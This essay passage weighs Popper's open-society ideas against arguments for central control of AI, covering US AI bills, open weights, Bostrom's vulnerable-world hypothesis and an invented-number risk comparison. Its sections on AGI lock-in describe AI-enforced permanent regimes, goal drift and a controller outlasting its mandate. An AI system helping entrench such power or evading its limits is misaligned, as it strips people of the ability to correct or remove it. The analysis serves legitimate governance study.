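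Howard's objection applies to the MONITOR Act, since a government office would decide who may release the most powerful models. But the alternative in the United States is no longer a free market. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Popper preferred general rules to official discretion, and by that standard a statute is better than an informal practice. The bill would still leave officials much discretion over what counts as safe.

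How much power such a law would concentrate depends partly on whether it overrides state laws and whether its duties vary with a developer's size. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft that would also have overridden the states' own AI laws. The three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so those laws would still apply if the federal regulator were lax. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version of the FRONTIER Act, whose duties varied with the size of the developer. Such a rule weakens Howard's point about newcomers, but only until a newcomer grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

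Howard's fear that companies will capture the regulator is harder to answer. Pfeffer and colleagues report that the technology industry spent 151 million euros on lobbying in Brussels in the first nine months of 2025. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Howard expected large companies to want strict licences that shut out their rivals. If Hashim is right about this draft, a company may also use its influence to get rules that hardly bind anyone.

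### What earlier international bodies suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) provides some historical evidence on whether to put authority in one place, drawn from how governments have organised cooperation on trade, the environment and other matters. The paper does not draw on Popper, and it is about international bodies rather than national licensing boards.

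Central bodies have advantages over scattered ones. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Where authority is scattered, treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a problem for the climate treaties, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Scattered bodies also favour rich participants, who can afford to send people to every meeting.

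But central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything it was responsible for suffers. An ineffective body may survive and block better attempts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", while a well-designed one could be better than what exists now.

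They picked their cases to illustrate each consideration, so the cases cannot show how often central bodies fail. A national parliament can also amend a law far more easily than 125 governments can amend a treaty. The point about a single target for lobbyists still applies, and it counts against the merged authority that Pfeffer and colleagues want. The suggested safeguards also still apply: regular renegotiation, and "sunset clauses", under which a body's powers expire unless legislators renew them. Popper would surely have approved of these safeguards, because they make somebody review the results and decide again.

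### Criticism, revision and removal

Popper's questions apply to any holder of power: can people criticise it, revise what it does, and remove it without violence? The answers differ for a company, a licensing board and a model that anyone can download.

Anyone may criticise an AI company, but the company largely decides which facts its critics get to see. It can revise a model easily if the model runs only on its own servers, because engineers can alter or withdraw it for every user at once. The public's control is weakest over removal, since it cannot dismiss the directors. Customers can leave, as More's extropians would recommend, but that achieves little if no rival offers anything as good, and it does nothing for people who were never customers and still bear some of the risk.

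A licensing board can be easier to remove, provided that legislators can abolish it and voters can dismiss the legislators. It can reverse a wrong refusal, but the applicant may have gone out of business by then. The board is harder to criticize if it keeps its tests secret or relies on the companies for expertise. Independence makes it harder for a bad government to influence the board, but also harder for voters to correct it. Howard's word "undemocratic" would be fair for a board that keeps its reasons secret and has no time limit, but much less fair for one that publishes its reasons, answers to the courts and needs renewal every few years.

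Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. Open release does best on criticism, because researchers with no ties to the developer can test the model, and no company or official can stop them. They still see less than Lawrence's experts would have seen in Horizon's code, because people can read code, while a model's parameters are billions of numbers. Each copy has to be revised separately, and the model cannot be removed, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have already made. Howard similarly argues that the spread of models is impossible to control.

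Popper's preference for small steps therefore does not plainly favour open weights, even though his distrust of concentrated power might seem to. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, but a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a model a month after publishing its weights can only warn people. This hardly matters for a modest model, because the harm stays small and everyone learns something, but it matters a great deal if the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Developers who withhold the weights can still publish them later, so they can release a model in stages, offering it through their own servers first and publishing the weights after outsiders have tested it.

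Howard would answer that waiting can have permanent effects too. While the weights stay private, the company with the best model can use it to build the next one, and its lead may grow until no competitor or government can check the company. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, while no one can undo a release, but the repeal would not take away a lead the company had already gained.

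## The case for central control when an error cannot be undone

Piecemeal engineering, Popper's method of small steps, works only if people survive their mistakes and can still correct them. With some technologies, a single error might make further trials impossible. People would have to prevent such an error the first time, and perhaps only a strong central authority could stop the most reckless actor from making it. Bostrom has developed this case in three papers since 2002. He does not base it on Popper, but it challenges the premise of Popper's method.

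### When there is no second trial

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Epidemics, world wars and the Chernobyl accident were terrible, but humanity recovered and learned from them. Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, so people must foresee new threats and pay to prevent them.

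A follower of Popper might propose smaller experiments. These help when the experimenter controls their size, as a government does when it tries out a new tax in one town, but not when anyone can take the dangerous step. Bostrom points out that even if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology, the ban would protect nobody if a less scrupulous country went ahead. He wanted a framework for international action and, as a last resort, would let a coalition of states use force against a country that refused to regulate, even before it had attacked anyone. A coalition that misjudged the danger would start a needless war, so his remedy also needs a way to catch errors.

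Bostrom (2006) argued in *What is a Singleton?* that any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no side dares to leave first. A singleton need not be a dictatorship. His examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. A singleton's inhabitants could disagree as much as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and could elect the people who decide its policy. A democratic world republic could pass Popper's test because voters could dismiss its government without bloodshed, although they might find it much harder to dissolve the republic itself.

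In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead build one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

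Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a grave crime, nobody can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

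Changing people's motives will not help much if one determined person can cause mass destruction, so Bostrom considers two other remedies. The first is policing that can intercept anyone who starts to prepare such an act. In his extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The second remedy is global governance that can compel states. He mentions a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. A national licensing law would not relieve the pressure from foreign rivals.

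Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build any of this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

### How AGI could make one regime permanent

An authority strong enough to prevent every irreversible mistake could also make one. In 2002 Bostrom counted a repressive world government among the existential risks, and he noted that a small group might form one if it controlled the first superintelligence. His 2006 paper explains that such a regime would be harder to correct than a single bad state because, if it stagnated, there would be no other states to overtake or invade it, take in its emigrants, or give its reformers a better-run example to point to.

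Past tyrants also died, and their successors often changed course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this limit too. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument starts from a scenario in which one power dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

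The engineers first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They then give the AGI the means to do so, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots also watch for anyone trying to build robots with other loyalties. The engineers store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy it. Because the AGIs in daily use will keep learning and their goals might drift, the engineers occasionally reload the original to check the others. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant.

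The robots would replace the helpers that Popper thought every ruler depended on, and the stored original would replace founders who die. But the argument depends on engineers being able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they fail, they might lock in a misreading of their own constitution. The argument also depends on nothing unforeseen bringing the regime down. Deutsch would doubt that, but MacAskill expects superintelligent planners to make few mistakes and new technologies to stop destabilizing regimes once there is little left to invent.

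A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. Lock-in could also happen in a world divided among several powers. If defence became much easier than attack, each power could hold its territory indefinitely and make its own constitution permanent. People living under a tyrant would then gain little from better regimes that could not reach them.

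The risk of lock-in supports the arguments of both sides. For those who fear concentrated power, a mistaken world authority is itself the error that prevents further trial and error. Those who want coordination can reply that an unregulated race is a likely way for one ruthless group to win and lock in its values. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive technological lead might share the benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever gains that lead.

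### The paradox of locking in openness

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that keeping the future open may itself require locking something in. People can keep exploring different values only if some hard-to-remove institution stops any one group from imposing its own. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes his advice that if lock-in will happen either way, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

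Popper's paradox of tolerance has a similar structure, since a tolerant society may have to use force against people who would destroy tolerance. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but lets parliament change most other things. This protects the means of correcting errors and leaves the rest open. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a threat to openness, and may decide wrongly. If that happens in Germany, judges can reinterpret the rule, and as a last resort Germans could adopt a new constitution. People living under an AGI that enforced a fixed definition of openness might be unable to reinterpret or replace it.

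In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. This is a good objection, because a power that can halt change for a while may be able to halt it for longer. Hanson also doubts that any regime could last forever, because he expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but a tyranny that lasted until then would still be a serious concern.

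The Crooked Timber post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions "that prevent empire" and keep many cultures alive. The criticism applies less to his later work, which proposes several such institutions.

### Limited powers, expiry dates and rivals

Someone who accepts Bostrom's problem but shares Popper's distrust of rulers would want an authority with as little power as possible. Bostrom's argument supports only an authority that could prevent the worst conflicts and suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. Such an authority would not need to run schools or set taxes. He also suggests that any surveillance system should operate only when several independent parties agree, and should show officials only the information they need.

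Surveillance equipment built for a narrow purpose can be put to wider use. Cameras that can spot someone assembling a bomb can also spot someone organising a strike. Bostrom himself uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. The Foresight proposal for a network of automated monitors has the same weakness. Bostrom's hypothesis also doesn't require the authority to be accountable. He says that, in theory, one superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough, which Popper would surely have rejected.

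Expiry dates are another safeguard. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends sunset clauses for all major new laws and institutions. He takes the idea from Thomas Jefferson, not Popper. Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. MacAskill cites the success of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The provisional start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

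Intelsat, however, had no army. An authority that commanded the only effective force could ignore its own expiry date, and it would have its whole term to prepare to do so. The lock-in mechanism might be used to prevent this, by building the authority's robots to stop obeying it on the day its mandate ends. MacAskill thinks countries might want AGI to enforce treaties between them, including temporary ones. But outsiders would have to verify the design before the authority took power, because they could not correct it afterwards.

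Those outsiders would need some power of their own, which is the argument for keeping rival centres of criticism. MacAskill suggests that armed forces should get their AI from several providers, that more than one branch of government should oversee it, and that AI systems should refuse to help with a coup. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could also bargain with the leading country, because they make chips or equipment that AI developers depend on. These proposals come closest to what Popper called the control of the controller. But rivals can restrain a leader only while they are nearly as strong, and AGI might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Rivals also have reason to race. A single project would avoid the race but might produce one overwhelmingly powerful entity. MacAskill looks for a compromise, such as a coalition of democracies that is well ahead of everyone else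 and balances power among its members.

### Larger reforms than Popper allowed

A treaty limiting AI development needs inspectors, the inspectors need access to private companies, and citizens need some way to stop the inspectors from abusing that access. Because these safeguards depend on one another, reforming one institution at a time may not be enough.

Alexander makes this argument about social reform in general. His book, *The Open Society as an Enemy*, defends the open society but rejects Popper's choice between reforming single institutions and rebuilding society as a whole as a false dichotomy, because a government can also tackle a group of connected problems together. He calls this "multifaceted social engineering" and explains it with an image from evolutionary biology, a landscape where each point is a combination of policies and the height of the ground shows how well society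 would do under it. A reformer who only ever steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one lies across the valley. Reaching the higher hill means changing several policies at once, and things may get worse before they get better.

His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's reforms in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted and enthusiastic public support, but neither planned every detail.

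The map makes this look easier than it is, since real reformers cannot see whether there is a higher hill. Still, Alexander's examples show that large reforms can remain correctable. The US Supreme Court struck down parts of the New Deal, British voters removed Attlee in 1951, and later governments sold most of the industries he had nationalised. By this standard, governments could adopt an ambitious set of AI treaties, inspections and safety rules together, provided they could still amend them. Alexander's argument gives much less support to a permanent world authority, because reformers need to be able to reverse a change that doesn't bring the improvement they hoped for.

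### What can anyone know in advance?

How much to prepare depends on what people can know about future technology. Popper's logical argument against historicism rules out predicting the content of a discovery, because anyone who could do so would already have made it. It does not rule out every forecast about AGI. People can still measure how fast AI is improving, estimate when it might reach a certain level, and prepare for harms that may never come, much as insurers set premiums without knowing who next year's burglars will be.

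Forethought reports that in August 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 per cent. The forecast does not cover how AGI would work, so Popper's argument does not refute it. It could still be wrong, because progress might stall if AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet.

Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge also counts against confident reassurance about technology. Bostrom recounts that in September 1933 Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford could not have foreseen Szilard's idea, so he should not have ruled it out. Likewise, nobody can know that Bostrom's urn of possible inventions contains no black balls, which are technologies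 that would by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

Bostrom adjusts his picture of the urn to allow for discoveries that people can partly foresee and prepare for. The balls have different textures, which give clues to their colour, and elastic bands join some of them, so that pulling out one brings others with it. People can tell, for instance, that a cheaper way to enrich uranium would make nuclear weapons easier to build, even if they don't know how it would work. They can hold back such research and speed up protective technology, such as systems for monitoring disease outbreaks.

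Bostrom also warns against waiting until a danger is obvious. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments have admitted the danger of nuclear war for decades and have still not removed it. This is a strong reason to prepare early, but a Popperian could fairly reply that an authority set up to prevent catastrophes could take credit for every year without one, and that citizens would find it hard to test whether it had made any difference.

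Popper's argument applies more strongly to predictions of permanent lock-in. Predicting that a regime will last forever means predicting that no future discovery will overthrow it, and nobody can know that. But MacAskill's argument does not require certainty, because even a modest chance of permanent tyranny is a serious matter.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose one authority controls every dangerous technology, prevents all catastrophes, and has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance that it becomes one within 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

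Suppose instead that a hundred independent actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of attempting a catastrophe. Over 50 years there are 5,000 chances for an attempt, and the probability that none occurs is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1 per cent. Bostrom argues more generally that if many actors can each take a harmful step alone, the chance that one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. But defences may stop some attempts.

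| Arrangement | Chance of disaster within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One controller, 2% risk a year | 64% |
| A hundred actors, no defences | 99% |
| A hundred actors, defences stop 80% of attempts | 63% |
| A hundred actors, defences stop 99% of attempts | 5% |

The two arrangements are about equally risky when defences stop 80 per cent of attempts. Together the hundred actors have roughly a 10 per cent chance per year of making an attempt, and the defences reduce the chance of a successful one to about 2 per cent, the same as the controller's.

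Those who favour central control dispute the assumption that defences can be so good. Bostrom thought in 2002 that self-replicating nanomachines would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, and the same may be true of other weapons. Those who favour central control can also dispute the 2 per cent annual risk assigned to the controller. If elections and divided powers cut that risk to 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years would fall to 5 per cent, as low as with the best defences in the table.

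Those who favour dispersed power, such as the Foresight authors, are more hopeful about defences, especially provably secure software. They doubt that a controller without rivals would stay so safe, or that it would prevent every catastrophe. They can also question whether the two disasters are equally bad. Civilisation might recover from the devastation Bostrom describes and learn from it, but by assumption nobody recovers from a permanent tyranny. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the chance that one of the hundred actors gets far enough ahead to become the tyrant.

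An expiry date on the controller's power would change the result more than any of these adjustments except the best defences or a much safer controller. A controller that gave up power after five years would run a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 64. Safety over the remaining 45 years would then depend on the defences it left behind, and there would be no benefit unless it stepped down.
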